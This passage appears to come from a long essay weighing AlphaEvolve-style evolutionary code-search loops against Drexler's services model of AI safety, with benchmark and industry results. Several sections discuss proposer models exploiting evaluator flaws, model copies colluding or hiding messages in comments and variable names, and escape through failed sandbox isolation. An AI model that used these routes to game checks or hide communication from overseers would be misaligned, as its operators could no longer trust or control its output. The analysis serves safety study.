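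Suppose we add a second evaluator that catches 99 out of 100 exploits. The chance that at least one exploit gets past both in a run of 100,000 falls to about 10%. But if the second evaluator has the same flaw as the first, it may catch none. Several scores from the same code are therefore a poor substitute for critics that different people built in different ways.

A common objection to Drexler's model is that capable AI systems might collude, and he answers that a good architecture gives them adversarial roles. A short, ordinary checking program has one advantage over the critics he describes, because it cannot collude with the proposer or be persuaded to accept a bad result. However, it tests only what its author thought to test. A language model that grades the candidates might notice more, but if it is similar to the proposer, it may overlook the same errors.

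How much this matters depends on the task. Sander's checker can determine exactly whether two circles overlap, so another critic would add little. Drexler discusses a similar case, software that comes with a formal proof of correctness, where the proof is either valid or invalid. If an evaluator instead measures a program's speed on a sample of inputs, its score only approximates what the user wants, because the program might be slow or wrong on other inputs. More critics would be useful in that case.

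The lack of human choice during a run is easier to reconcile with Drexler's views. In 2019 Drexler argued that basic research could be safe and effective with relatively little human guidance, while people should closely guide the development of applications. By this standard, nobody needs to approve each of the thousands of candidate packings. People choose the problem, the evaluator and the budget beforehand, and they can decide afterwards whether to use the result.

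AlphaEvolve usually returns a single best program, which limits that later decision. Drexler thought that AI planners should offer people a set of options and compare them by Pareto criteria. These criteria rule out an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. AlphaEvolve could support this, since its evaluator can return several scores and its database keeps programs of different kinds. A user could then choose, for example, between a faster program and one that is easier to read.

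A loop can also fall short of the open agency model and still be a service. Drexler writes that for narrow tasks, such as playing board games and driving cars, even a unitary agent may be efficient and unproblematic. He recommends diverse critics and human choice for consequential tasks that combine many skills over time. Packing circles is not such a task. Even for those larger tasks, he claims only, in his November 2025 post, that organizing AI systems this way reduces risk without eliminating it, and that it leaves some failures unaddressed.

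## The case that the general model inside breaks the services picture

In 2019 Drexler expected broad capability to come from combining narrower parts, and a heading in his report reads "Broad capabilities are best built by composing well-focused competencies". The companies behind Gemini, GPT and Claude did the opposite, first training one very broad network and then adapting it to particular jobs. Drexler's later open agency model allows such a network to fill a narrow role. His critics doubt that this is enough to save the services picture, citing either the cost of general models or what the models contain.

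### One expensive model, many cheap tasks

Many readers took the 2019 report to describe a world in which developers train a separate model for each task, using just enough computation to do it well. Automation would then spread gradually, starting with the tasks cheapest to automate. Drexler may not have meant this, but it was a reasonable picture while training was cheap. By 2023, when GPT-4 came out, a good model could take around 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and critics pointed out that nobody would repeat that training for every task.

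In a hypothetical example from that debate, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Alternatively, a company can spend $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion to adapt it to each task. For n tasks, separate systems cost $1,000n billion in total, and the general model costs $(999 + n) billion.

| Number of tasks | Separate systems | General model, adapted | General model, cost per task |
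|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion |
| 10 | $10,000 billion | $1,009 billion | $100.9 billion |
| 100 | $100,000 billion | $1,099 billion | about $11 billion |

The general model costs the same for a single task but about a tenth as much for ten, and an eleventh task adds $1 billion instead of $1 trillion.

A general model also changes when tasks are automated. Companies using separate systems automate the most profitable tasks first and the others as they can afford them. With a general model, they can automate almost nothing until somebody has spent the $999 billion, and then almost everything soon after. Real models become general gradually, so the change would be less abrupt than in the example. One guess from 2023 was that going from automating a few valuable tasks to automating nearly all human work would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times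 as much training computation.

AlphaEvolve's costs are divided in the same way. Google trained Gemini for many purposes, and a user who wants to pack circles adds only a starting program, an evaluator and some computing time. Sander's circle-packing run cost so little because Anthropic had already paid to train the model.

The objection weakens Drexler's forecast of how developers would build services more than it weakens his claim that services are what people want. A heading in his introduction reads "The services model abstracts functionality from implementation", meaning that a service is defined by what it does, not by what is inside it. If developers can turn one model into a thousand services with little work, services are easier to produce than he thought.

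However, the same arithmetic weakens his argument about incentives. In 2019 he could say that a unified agent would be expensive and that nobody needed one. The most expensive part of such an agent now exists, because companies built it to sell services. In the example, a developer who wants an open-ended agent may need to spend only the last $1 billion. People would then build agents even if they were only slightly better than services.

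Running costs, however, favor specialized models for high-volume tasks, because a general model costs more per call than a small specialized one. Sander's 14 model calls cost about $2 each. If it took $10,000 to train a specialized proposer that was equally good and half the price, he would have to make about 10,000 calls to recover the money. The general model is the obvious choice for a single overnight run, but it may not be for a company that runs large searches on similar problems every week.

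How much a system can specialize also depends on the task. Translation may need only modest breadth to be good enough, while running a company probably benefits from as much breadth as anyone can supply. Proposing programs for unfamiliar problems seems closer to running a company, since nobody knows beforehand which idea will help.

### Few suppliers and a common ancestor

High fixed costs limit how many companies can supply general models. The 2023 critics expected only a handful of suppliers, and thought a company a hundred times behind the leader would have almost no customers. CAIS is compatible with this, since one company could run every service. But Drexler's advice relies on diverse, competing systems that check one another, and such systems are harder to find if most services contain one of three or four models.

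It also matters who decides which services to build. If a general model decides, CAIS differs little from an economy that one AI plans. If the company that owns the model tries to develop every product itself, it needs either an enormous staff or AI that does most of the work, which leads back to central planning. With AlphaEvolve, users decide, so control stays dispersed even though every run depends on Google's model. Dispersed control has its own risk because some users will want an autonomous agent, and people were trying to turn GPT-4 into one within months of its release.

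Services that share a model also inherit its flaws. Engineers often protect a system by adding a backup, which works only if the backup is unlikely to fail at the same time. Two services adapted from the same model may fail on the same input.

An evaluator written as ordinary code isn't derived from such a model, and it reliably removes flaws that lower the score. If a model often makes mistakes with array indices, many of its programs crash, and the user loses only some computing time.

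Selection cannot supply an idea that the model never proposes. If loops in physics, chip design and logistics all use the same proposer, they may all miss the same kind of solution, and the scores won't reveal the gap. The methods that keep AlphaEvolve's database varied don't solve this, because they can only sort programs the model has already written. Using several models, as ShinkaEvolve does, helps to the extent that their gaps differ.

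An evaluator also tests only what its author chose to measure. Suppose a proposer often writes code that doesn't check its input carefully enough, and a thousand companies use that proposer to speed up their servers. Their evaluators measure speed and check the answers to normal requests, so all thousand companies may adopt programs with the same security hole. A thousand human programmers would leave holes too, but an attacker would have to find them separately.

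The evaluator can also lose its independence. If a user asks a coding assistant to help write the tests, and the assistant uses the same model as the loop, the tests may miss the errors that the proposer tends to make.

A shared underlying model does make repairs easier, because the developer can correct a flaw once for everyone. When Google changes AlphaEvolve's default model, new experiments automatically get both the corrections and any new flaws.

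### Whether many copies amount to one system

Some critics went further in 2023 and argued that AI was moving toward one huge system that acts as a unified entity. Drexler had described an economy of modular services, but three companies were selling three large models. All copies of a model have the same weights, so they share whatever values and knowledge training gave them. The critics argued that if these copies ever acted against people's interests, they would act together rather than form rival factions.

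Defenders of CAIS replied that GPT-4 was more general than earlier systems but not more unified. Its many copies answered separate requests without coordinating, and each behaved differently depending on its prompt. This was a fair description of GPT-4 as people then used it, but it gives little assurance about more capable models that can exchange messages and work for days.

In AlphaEvolve, copies of Gemini can communicate in a limited way. One copy can leave a comment or an odd variable name in a candidate program, and if that program scores well, later copies will see it. An operator could remove comments and give every variable a standard name before storing the program. That would leave much less room for hidden messages, but it would also remove explanations that help later copies improve the code.

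Copies of the model may act alike without exchanging messages. If a certain kind of prompt leads one copy to look for a shortcut in the evaluator, it will probably have the same effect on others. That would produce many similar failures without a plan. The copies would still fall far short of a unified agent, which would have to carry an aim from one call to the next and act on it.

### Soares's dilemma

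In a post assessing several approaches to AI safety, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that dividing AI into services leads to one of two bad outcomes. Either the division leaves out the essential part of intelligence, so the services are too weak to matter, or one of the services contains enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend.

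Soares's standard for what matters is a "pivotal act", an action large enough to end the danger that somebody will build a catastrophic AI. A record circle packing falls far short of that, so he could accept that AlphaEvolve packs circles safely without changing his mind about services. Only loops that do much more consequential work would seriously test his claim.

He expects one capable component to cause so much trouble because of what he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point a system's capabilities will start to generalize across many domains, while the properties that kept it aligned will generalize much less well and may break. An AlphaEvolve user could then infer little about the next proposer from months of safe runs with the current one. The tests that justified the evaluator, settings and prompts could become out of date even if none of those had changed.

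The development of these loops partly supports him. Unlike FunSearch, AlphaEvolve benefits from larger language models, which suggests that a growing part of the useful intelligence is in the proposer. The arrangement around the model still matters, but the loop's code is fairly simple, and most future improvement will probably come from better models.

Drexler's answer to this challenge allows for very intelligent components. Section 20 of his report is titled "Collusion among superintelligent oracles can readily be avoided", where an oracle is an AI system that answers questions. He argues that a system can be trustworthy even if its parts are not, and that collusion between the parts is "fragile and easily disrupted". People can therefore use a component whose aims they don't know, as long as other components have no reason to help it deceive its users.

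This answers Soares's point when the evaluator is exact, as Sander's checker is. Whatever aims the general model may have had, the user needs to trust only the checker and the machine's isolation, which is much easier than establishing what those aims were.

For other tasks, the answer is incomplete, because a proposer can exploit a flaw in a far less intelligent evaluator without an accomplice. Section 20 is about intelligent systems that check one another, and the basic loop has only one such system. Adding a language model from a different developer as a grader would fit his argument better.

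People can read an oracle's answer, compare it with others and decide to do nothing, but the loop has to run a candidate program to find out how good it is. A quick check beforehand can reject some dangerous code, but the isolation has to contain every candidate that passes, including those the evaluator will then reject.

A highly general component could also be surrounded with formal specifications. People would build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and a program would check every design the component proposed against it. Nobody would have to trust the component, but the model would have to be accurate enough that no design could pass by exploiting its errors. Critics suspect that this only moves the problem elsewhere, since some component still has to produce the designs that have large effects. The proposal does show what kind of evaluator would be needed for tasks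 that matter much more than packing circles.

Soares seems right that using a general model to propose programs brings some of the alignment problem into the loop. It is harder to argue that it brings in the whole problem when the model's input is text, the programs run on a sealed machine, and an exact test decides which ones come out. The user has to rely more on the model's good behavior as the test becomes less exact and the resulting program is used more widely.

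### Abilities that the task never uses

Another objection starts from a premise in Drexler's own report. Section 8 is titled "Strong optimization can strongly constrain AI capabilities, behavior, and effects", and a heading in section 11 reads "Optimization pressures sharpen task focus". Drexler relies on this pressure to help keep his translator on task.

The capabilities that optimization removes depend on what is being optimized. An AlphaEvolve run optimizes candidate programs and leaves Gemini's weights unchanged. After thousands of candidates, the best circle-packing solver may be highly specialized, but Gemini has the same capabilities in chemistry, persuasion and computer security as it did at the start. Gemini's earlier training favored breadth because Google wants to sell one model for many uses.

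Drexler's claim therefore holds for the program that the loop produces but not for the proposer. The proposer is a general language model, and only its prompt and what the surrounding code does with its reply make it narrow. Anyone who controls the prompt can give it a different role with one sentence, which wouldn't work on a network that can only translate.

The difference matters when something goes wrong. Suppose an operator accidentally connects the evaluation machine to the internet. A network that can output only the positions of circles will almost certainly do nothing with the connection. A general model outputs programs, and it can write ones that open network connections and use them. Its unused abilities may never cause harm while the isolation works, but they greatly increase the damage one mistake could do.

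Drexler partly answers this in section 21, under the heading "Bounding task focus does not require bounding world knowledge". But the language model that proposes candidates isn't under the pressure that narrows his translator, and it has a wider interface because the search loop runs what it writes.

Drexler comes closer to the case of a general model in Section 7 of the report, where he considers systems that learn in open-ended, human-like ways and then perform bounded tasks. He thinks they can provide useful services, but warns that this kind of learning "brings unique risks". The 2019 report therefore allows for a general model that proposes candidates, without treating it as just another narrow tool.

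Developers also can't easily tell which abilities are useless. A model that had learned only standard optimization methods might not have thought of starting Sander's circles from honeycomb patterns. A developer who removes every ability that seems irrelevant may lose useful ideas like that one.

Developers can recover some of the narrowness in other ways. They can adapt a general model to one class of problems and compress it, which removes some unused ability and lowers running costs, though the smaller model may still have the original model's flaws. Drexler also suggests in section 9 that "Providing external capabilities can constrain internal capabilities". If a proposer can call an exact geometry program, its developers have less reason to build the same skill into the model.

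A simpler option is to restrict what the proposer can express. An operator could replace ordinary Python with a small language that has no commands for files or networks. The model would be unchanged, but far less of its knowledge could affect anything outside the run. This would make its interface more like the translator's, but it would also exclude some good programs.

### What each side should expect to see

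Both sides expect most runs to finish on time and return a program, so ordinary successes do not help decide between them. They should expect different results when the proposer becomes stronger, the task becomes larger or a safeguard fails. The predictions in the table are extrapolations from the arguments above, not forecasts that Drexler or Soares made about these loops.

| Comparison | If the services picture holds | If the general model breaks it |
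|---|---|---|
| Loop against a purpose-built optimizer | Either may win, depending on the task, and specialists keep an advantage where volume is high | The general model wins on more and more tasks with little work specific to each |
| Fixed loop against a free-running agent with the same model and budget | The loop, or an agent with equally clear limits, stays competitive as tasks grow | The loop falls behind on large tasks, and the best results go to systems with fewer limits |
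| Old proposer against a stronger one, with the same evaluator and isolation | Scores rise, and any failures come from flaws that operators can find and repair | New kinds of failure appear with each stronger model, even after repairs |
| Unrelated users of the same proposer | Failures differ because the evaluators differ | The same failures appear in many places and follow the model |
| General proposer against a specialized one, after a safeguard fails | The damage is similar, because neither does more than its role requires | The general model does much more damage |

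Replacing the proposer is probably the easiest of these tests to carry out, because a user only has to rerun an old task with a newer model. It would show little about bounds unless the old evaluator had a flaw that the weaker model missed.

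## Results against purpose-built optimizers and human experts

Google DeepMind has used both a purpose-built optimizer and an evolutionary loop to look for ways to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, with as few multiplications as possible. AlphaTensor, which Fawzi and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2022, works only on this problem. AlphaEvolve, which was applied to it in 2025, used a general model that Google had trained for many other purposes. Three years of progress separate the two systems, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment.

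### Two ways to look for a multiplication algorithm

The schoolbook method multiplies two 2×2 matrices with eight multiplications, two for each of the four entries in the result. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Two of his seven products are

ρ₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and ρ₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂.

They add up to a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the top right entry of the result. This alone saves no multiplications, but the top left entry also uses ρ₂, and enough sharing of this kind removes one multiplication.

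Strassen's method also works on larger matrices. A 4×4 matrix consists of four 2×2 blocks, so one can apply the method to the blocks and then again inside each block, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Any saving at 4×4 repeats at every level of a larger calculation. Matrices with 4,096 rows and columns have six such levels, so a 4×4 method that uses 48 multiplications would need about 12% fewer multiplications in total than one that uses 49.

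Mathematicians write the task as a tensor, here a three-dimensional table of numbers that records which products go into which entry of the result. Writing this tensor as a sum of R simple terms gives an algorithm with R multiplications, so the goal is to find a sum with few terms.

AlphaTensor searched for the sum directly. Fawzi and colleagues turned the task into a single-player game in which each move subtracts a simple term from the tensor and the goal is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to play it.

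AlphaEvolve searched for a program that finds the sum. Novikov and colleagues gave it a standard numerical method that starts with random terms and adjusts them until they add up to the tensor. The evaluator ran each candidate program on a set of matrix sizes, with several random starts for each, and scored it on the shortest sum it found and how often it found that sum. Numerical methods tend to produce values such as 0.4998, which would make the multiplication slightly wrong, so the evaluator rounded every value to the nearest whole or half number.

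In the example Novikov and colleagues show, Gemini changed the program over 15 mutations. The evolved program adds random noise to the search and reduces some of it over time, discourages very large values, and gradually pushes the numbers toward integers and half-integers. The evolutionary loop had therefore produced a purpose-built optimizer. AlphaTensor's developers had to design a game and train a network for one class of problem, while AlphaEvolve's users had to write a starting program and an evaluator.

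| | AlphaTensor | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it searches | Sums of simple terms | Programs that look for such sums |
| What people built for this problem | A game and a neural network trained to play it | A starting program, an evaluator and a prompt |
| Where the progress accumulates | In the network's weights | In the text of the programs |
| Best 4×4 result | 47 multiplications, in arithmetic with only 0 and 1 | 48 multiplications, with complex numbers |
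| What a different kind of problem requires | A new game and new training | A new starting program, evaluator and prompt |

### The 4×4 record and its rivals

AlphaTensor's 47 multiplications are fewer than AlphaEvolve's 48, but its method works only in an arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and subtracting are the same operation there, so terms cancel that would not cancel with ordinary numbers. For ordinary numbers, according to Novikov and colleagues, nobody had improved on 49 in 56 years. They add in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications existed, but could not be applied recursively to larger matrices.

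They also call AlphaEvolve the first method to find an algorithm with 48 multiplications, which is doubtful. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, note that Igor Kaporin had already announced a similar result. Kaporin's paper appeared in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve, and used nonlinear least squares, a classical numerical technique. If his result holds up, a specialist using a conventional method found a 48-multiplication algorithm before AlphaEvolve did.

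However, AlphaEvolve did not rediscover Kaporin's algorithm. Dumas and colleagues cite 2026 work by Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, who report that no change of coordinates turns one algorithm into the other and that Kaporin's requires complex numbers.

AlphaEvolve's algorithm also used complex numbers at first, which is a practical drawback because a computer needs at least three ordinary multiplications for each complex one. Dumas and colleagues removed the complex numbers by hand-guided algebra. Certain changes of coordinates convert one valid algorithm into another with the same number of multiplications, and they found a change that makes every coefficient a fraction. The resulting algorithm works in any arithmetic that allows division by 2, and needs 315 other operations, most of them additions. A follow-up by the same three mathematicians, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm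 for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), improves its numerical accuracy. They describe the conversion as "a crucial first step toward demonstrating their practical viability", so the record algorithm is not yet a faster way to multiply matrices on a real computer.

The results for other matrix sizes are better evidence about specialists in general than the 4×4 result that got the headlines. AlphaEvolve beat the best known number of multiplications on 14 of the 16 sizes in the white paper's main list and equaled it on the other two. For example, it reduced the number needed to multiply a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix from 66 to 63. The 16 earlier records came from mathematicians working by hand, least-squares solvers and custom search programs. None belonged to AlphaTensor, which other specialists had matched or passed at these sizes by 2025.

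Most of these results started from the simple program, but for some sizes Novikov and colleagues got further by building their own ideas into it. The loop's results here are clearly competitive with those of the purpose-built tools. Its cost is harder to judge, because a fair estimate would include some share of the cost of training Gemini.

### Records that anyone can check

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them, improved on it for about 20%, and fell short on the remaining 5% or so. Many of the matched constructions may already be optimal.

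The improvements vary widely in size, though each counts equally toward the 20% of problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record. On a problem about the sums and differences of finite sets of whole numbers, it raised the bound from 1.1446 to 1.1584, or about 1.2%. On Paul Erdős's problem about the overlap between two sets, it lowered the bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924, or about five parts in a million.

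DeepMind selected these problems, and all of them suited the method, but the breadth is still impressive. A specialist who holds one of these records may have spent years on that problem, while AlphaEvolve worked through the whole collection from simple or random starting points. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve often needs less tailoring by experts than a traditional approach, though they acknowledge that mathematical insight helps in setting up a problem.

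In March 2026 DeepMind reported new results on Ramsey numbers. The Ramsey number R(3,13) is the smallest number of guests at which a party must include either three people who all know one another or thirteen who are all strangers to one another. To show that this number is at least 61, one has to describe a party of 60 people with neither group. Znews' *Google gây sốc*, a Vietnamese press report, lists five bounds that AlphaEvolve improved.

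| Ramsey number | Old lower bound | New lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| R(3,13) | 60 | 61 |
| R(3,18) | 99 | 100 |
| R(4,13) | 138 | 139 |
| R(4,14) | 147 | 148 |
| R(4,15) | 158 | 159 |

AlphaEvolve set new records for five Ramsey numbers. Each bound rose by only one, but the old records had stood for six to twenty years. According to Znews, DeepMind's study covers 28 Ramsey numbers and describes four families of search algorithms that AlphaEvolve produced for them, some starting from random graphs and others from algebraic patterns. AlphaEvolve set records in 18% of the 28 cases, close to the rate in the 2025 collection.

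Outsiders can check results like these without relying much on the company that reports them. A party of 60 people contains about five trillion groups of thirteen, but a standard program can rule out most of them without looking at each one, and anyone with the list of who knows whom can run such a program. Outsiders can also check the matrix algorithms by program, and Dumas and colleagues attached a short one to their paper that verifies theirs. It is harder to check how many runs failed, how much the runs cost and how much people helped.

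### What Google and its customers report

Almost all the evidence for AlphaEvolve's industrial results comes from the companies involved. The best known figure, from 2025, concerns Borg, the software that assigns jobs to the machines in Google's data centers. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning these jobs, and Google says the change saves 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, Garattoni reported in *Nova IA do Google é capaz de criar e aperfeiçoar algoritmos*. That is a lot of computing for a company of Google's size.

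Novikov and colleagues summed up the first year in a post of May 7, 2026. The table gives the results outside chip design and AI training with the clearest figures. All the figures come from Google or the customer.

| Where | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing (DeepConsensus, a model that corrects reading errors) | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants | The model before the changes |
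| Power grids | A neural network finds a workable solution in over 88% of cases | 14% before |
| Google's Spanner database | 20% less write amplification | The earlier rules for organizing stored data |
| Quantum computing (Google's Willow processor) | Circuits with ten times lower error | Conventionally optimized circuits |
| FM Logistic, a logistics company | 10.4% more efficient routes | Solutions that were already heavily optimized |
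| WPP, an advertising company | 10% gains in accuracy | Manual optimization of its models |
| Schrödinger, a maker of chemistry software | About four times faster training and use of molecular models | Not specified |

The most dramatic result is for power grids, where operators must decide how much each power station should produce so that demand is met and no line carries too much, preferably at low cost. Google already had a neural network for this, but 86% of its proposals broke some physical limit and needed expensive correction. AlphaEvolve's changes brought that below 12%. However, a workable solution isn't necessarily a cheap one. Pushmeet Kohli, one of AlphaEvolve's developers, says it showed potential to benefit grids "in simulations". No operator seems to be running a grid on it yet.

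Write amplification is the amount of data a database writes to disk divided by the amount a user asked it to store. If a database writes 10 gigabytes to store one, a 20% reduction brings that down to eight. Unlike the grid result, this one comes from a system that Google itself uses.

FM Logistic says the better routes save more than 15,000 kilometers a year. If "10.4% more efficient" means 10.4% shorter, the original routes totaled about 145,000 kilometers a year, roughly what one or two long-distance trucks drive. Even if the gain is real, it may involve only a small part of the company's business.

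The post presents a selection of AlphaEvolve's greatest successes and gives no failure rate. Its one direct comparison of speed with human experts concerns rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve found better rules in two days, whereas earlier work had taken people months. They don't say how long people spent preparing the evaluator, which could easily have taken more than two days.

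Several of these systems were purpose-built tools before AlphaEvolve improved them. DeepConsensus and the grid network were specialized neural networks and remained so, and AlphaEvolve had no part in their daily work after improving them. For much of AlphaEvolve's commercial use, it is therefore slightly misleading to ask whether a general loop beats a specialist, because customers end up with a better specialist. Drexler's model predicts roughly this division of labor, with some services building and improving others.

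Google made AlphaEvolve generally available on Google Cloud in July 2026, so outside users can now try it on their own problems. Their results should eventually provide evidence not selected by Google.

### The same budget without the loop

A strong language model, asked the same question several hundred times, might do as well as AlphaEvolve, so a good result from AlphaEvolve does not show that the evolutionary loop produced it. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested this possibility on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems.

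They compared three methods, each with a budget of $20 per problem, using Gemini 2.5 models. ShinkaEvolve, the open-source loop by Lange and colleagues, stood in for AlphaEvolve, which they could not run. In independent sampling, they gave the model the same prompt repeatedly and kept the best program. In sequential sampling, they generated a batch of programs, put a random selection of those that ran successfully into the next prompt, and repeated this for a few rounds. Neither simple method gives high-scoring programs a better chance of appearing in the prompt.

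Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four. The table shows five of the problems, and higher numbers are better for all five.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve (published) | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
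| 26 circles in a square | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Points with no very small triangle among them | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

The simple methods were also faster, taking one to three hours per problem compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can run many samples at once. Risi works at Sakana AI, which made ShinkaEvolve, and Gideoni did part of the work as an intern there, so they had no obvious reason to make ShinkaEvolve look bad.

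Other kinds of task gave similar results. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten problems from ALE-Bench, a benchmark of difficult optimization tasks, when each method could write 50 programs. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions, but independent sampling matched or beat it in only two. Gideoni and colleagues also cite Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026), who found a very simple loop competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding mathematical proofs, even with budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

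The sphere problem is the main exception. AlphaEvolve's result of 593 is far ahead of every other method's in the comparison. Gideoni and colleagues think AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts, and either could explain the gap. So could some advantage of AlphaEvolve over ShinkaEvolve, which scored lowest. Distinguishing between these explanations would require running AlphaEvolve under the same conditions. The study also ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so chance could have had a large effect on its scores.

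An evolutionary loop should help when a good program needs several separate ideas. Suppose it needs three, and the model produces each one in 1 of every 50 attempts. Independent sampling has to produce all three in a single program, which happens once in 50³ = 125,000 attempts. A loop that keeps each gain and looks for the ideas one after another needs about 150 attempts. If one good idea is enough, independent sampling finds it about as fast as the loop does.

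This fits the other evidence fairly well. The matrix program grew through 15 mutations, and AlphaEvolve did clearly worse on matrix multiplication when Novikov and colleagues made it start from the same program every time. But circle packing seems to need a good starting pattern and a competent numerical method, and a strong model can often write both in one go. The largest gain in Sander's overnight run came from a single reply, which is consistent with this.

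Sequential sampling is a loop, since it feeds earlier programs back to the model, and it did better on average than independent sampling. The study therefore casts more doubt on elaborate rules for choosing parents and keeping a population varied than on the basic practice of building on earlier attempts. But the evidence on those rules is mixed. The developers of *CodeEvolve*, whose loop evolves several groups of programs in parallel, report that it beat both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with the same budgets. They were testing their own system, but the result suggests that a loop's design can make some difference.

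Drexler's model depends little on whether AlphaEvolve outperforms independent sampling followed by a scoring program. The sampling method is an even simpler service, with less memory and a more predictable cost. If it does equally well on many tasks, bounded services are easier to build than AlphaEvolve's design suggests, and more of the credit for the results belongs to the language model and the people who set up the problem.

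### What people put into the setup

Gideoni and colleagues measured two of the human contributions separately. They ran ShinkaEvolve three times on the packing of 26 circles with its usual prompt, which tells the model the best known result and gives advice such as placing larger circles in the center and smaller ones at the edges. All three runs reached the bound that ShinkaEvolve's developers had published. With a prompt that left out such advice, only one of three runs did. Three runs are very few, but the difference is a reason for caution in comparing systems that used different prompts.

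Changing the mathematical formulation had a larger effect. One of AlphaEvolve's problems concerns an uncertainty inequality, a limit on how sharply a function and its frequency spectrum can both be concentrated. The aim is to find a function that gives a low number. AlphaEvolve and every method in the comparison searched within a family of functions mathematicians had described in 2017, and each lowered the number from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a wider family, and all three methods reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. This further reduction was about 20 times as large as the one from the original search.

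People had chosen that formulation, and the methods could not change it. The evaluator would have rejected or misread any function from outside the family, no matter how good the program that produced it was.

Comparisons between AlphaEvolve and human experts are nearly always between experts who have AlphaEvolve and experts who do not. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, for example, experts using AlphaEvolve needed months of revision. The underlying model matters too. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does better as that model improves, and it can write hundreds of programs overnight for $20, which no human expert does.

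### Tasks that a program can score

AlphaEvolve can work only on tasks where a program can grade the result. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes tasks that require manual experiments. In Drexler's model, "comprehensive" means covering every task that people want done, so it matters how many of those tasks a program could grade.

Mathematical constructions are the easiest to score, because a question such as whether two circles overlap has a definite answer. Much of computing is nearly as easy, because a program can measure speed or memory use directly, though only on the inputs someone chose to test. In other areas, the score is only a proxy. The grid network, for example, is scored in a simulation, which may leave out things that matter on a real grid.

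Some tasks have no good proxy measure of quality. Drexler's favorite example of a service is translation, but two excellent translations of a novel can differ in nearly every sentence, and no formula ranks them. Teaching a child or negotiating a contract is even harder to score, because the result depends on how other people react and may take months to appear.

Part of the limit is the time it takes to score each candidate. Novikov and colleagues consider it practical to spend 100 hours of computing on a single candidate, because a run needs only thousands of candidates and many computers can share the work. A laboratory experiment could also provide a score, but if each experiment took a week, testing 1,000 candidates one after another would take 19 years, and even 100 laboratories working in parallel would need ten weeks. Robotic laboratories or better simulations could make more such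 tasks practical. Schrödinger's result is a small step of this kind, since faster molecular models let chemists test more candidates on a computer before making any.

AlphaEvolve can also use a language model as a grader, which in theory covers almost anything that a person could judge from text. But these scores vary from one attempt to the next, as do the scores of many programs that contain a language model. A search that picks the highest of many noisy scores therefore selects partly for luck. If 50 programs are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, the highest score will be almost 7 points too high on average.

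Gideoni and colleagues saw something like this when they compared methods for designing scaffolds, which are fixed sequences of calls to a language model, to answer mathematics competition questions. The scaffolds that the search methods chose were more than 10 points less accurate on new questions than on those used for selection. A human-designed scaffold, which asks the model several times and takes the most common answer, lost only about 5 points. With more careful testing, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling performed equally well. Retesting the most promising fifth of the scaffolds with more repetitions made the search noticeably more reliable, so spending more on testing can reduce the problem of noise. A grader that consistently rewards the wrong thing is a worse problem, because repeated testing will not correct it.

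An evolutionary loop is therefore far from comprehensive on its own. Drexler's model does not require it to be, since other services can do what it cannot. The limit matters more if people build new services mainly with such loops, because progress would then be rapid on whatever a program can measure and slower on the rest.

### Who defines the search

In 2018, Drexler expected people to keep defining the search space of each automated system for some time. This forecast is about the first two of Google Cloud's four steps for using AlphaEvolve: define, measure, optimize and apply.

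People still do most of the work of defining the problem, and they usually provide the measure for scoring solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* confirms this for mathematics. The search loop fully automates only the optimizing, and a person normally decides whether to apply the result, so Drexler's forecast is broadly right eight years later.

Drexler was describing a time when people set the ranges that an optimizer searches, but in the matrix work Gemini set such ranges itself, inside a larger search that people had defined. The starting program listed settings and a range of values to try for each, such as a learning rate between 0.05 and 0.3. Gemini lowered that range to between 0.01 and 0.2 and added eleven new settings with their own ranges, such as how much random noise to use.

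Models may take on more of the work of formulating problems. A coding assistant can already help a user configure an AlphaEvolve experiment, and a capable model could probably suggest a wider family of functions for the uncertainty inequality if asked. Gideoni and colleagues call this kind of more open-ended search an exciting direction for future work, since existing loops leave the most important parts of a problem fixed. But a loop that could rewrite its own problem and evaluator would lose one of the main limits on a run. A person could still approve each new formulation before the search resumes, though this would slow the process.

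## Results against agents that work without a fixed loop

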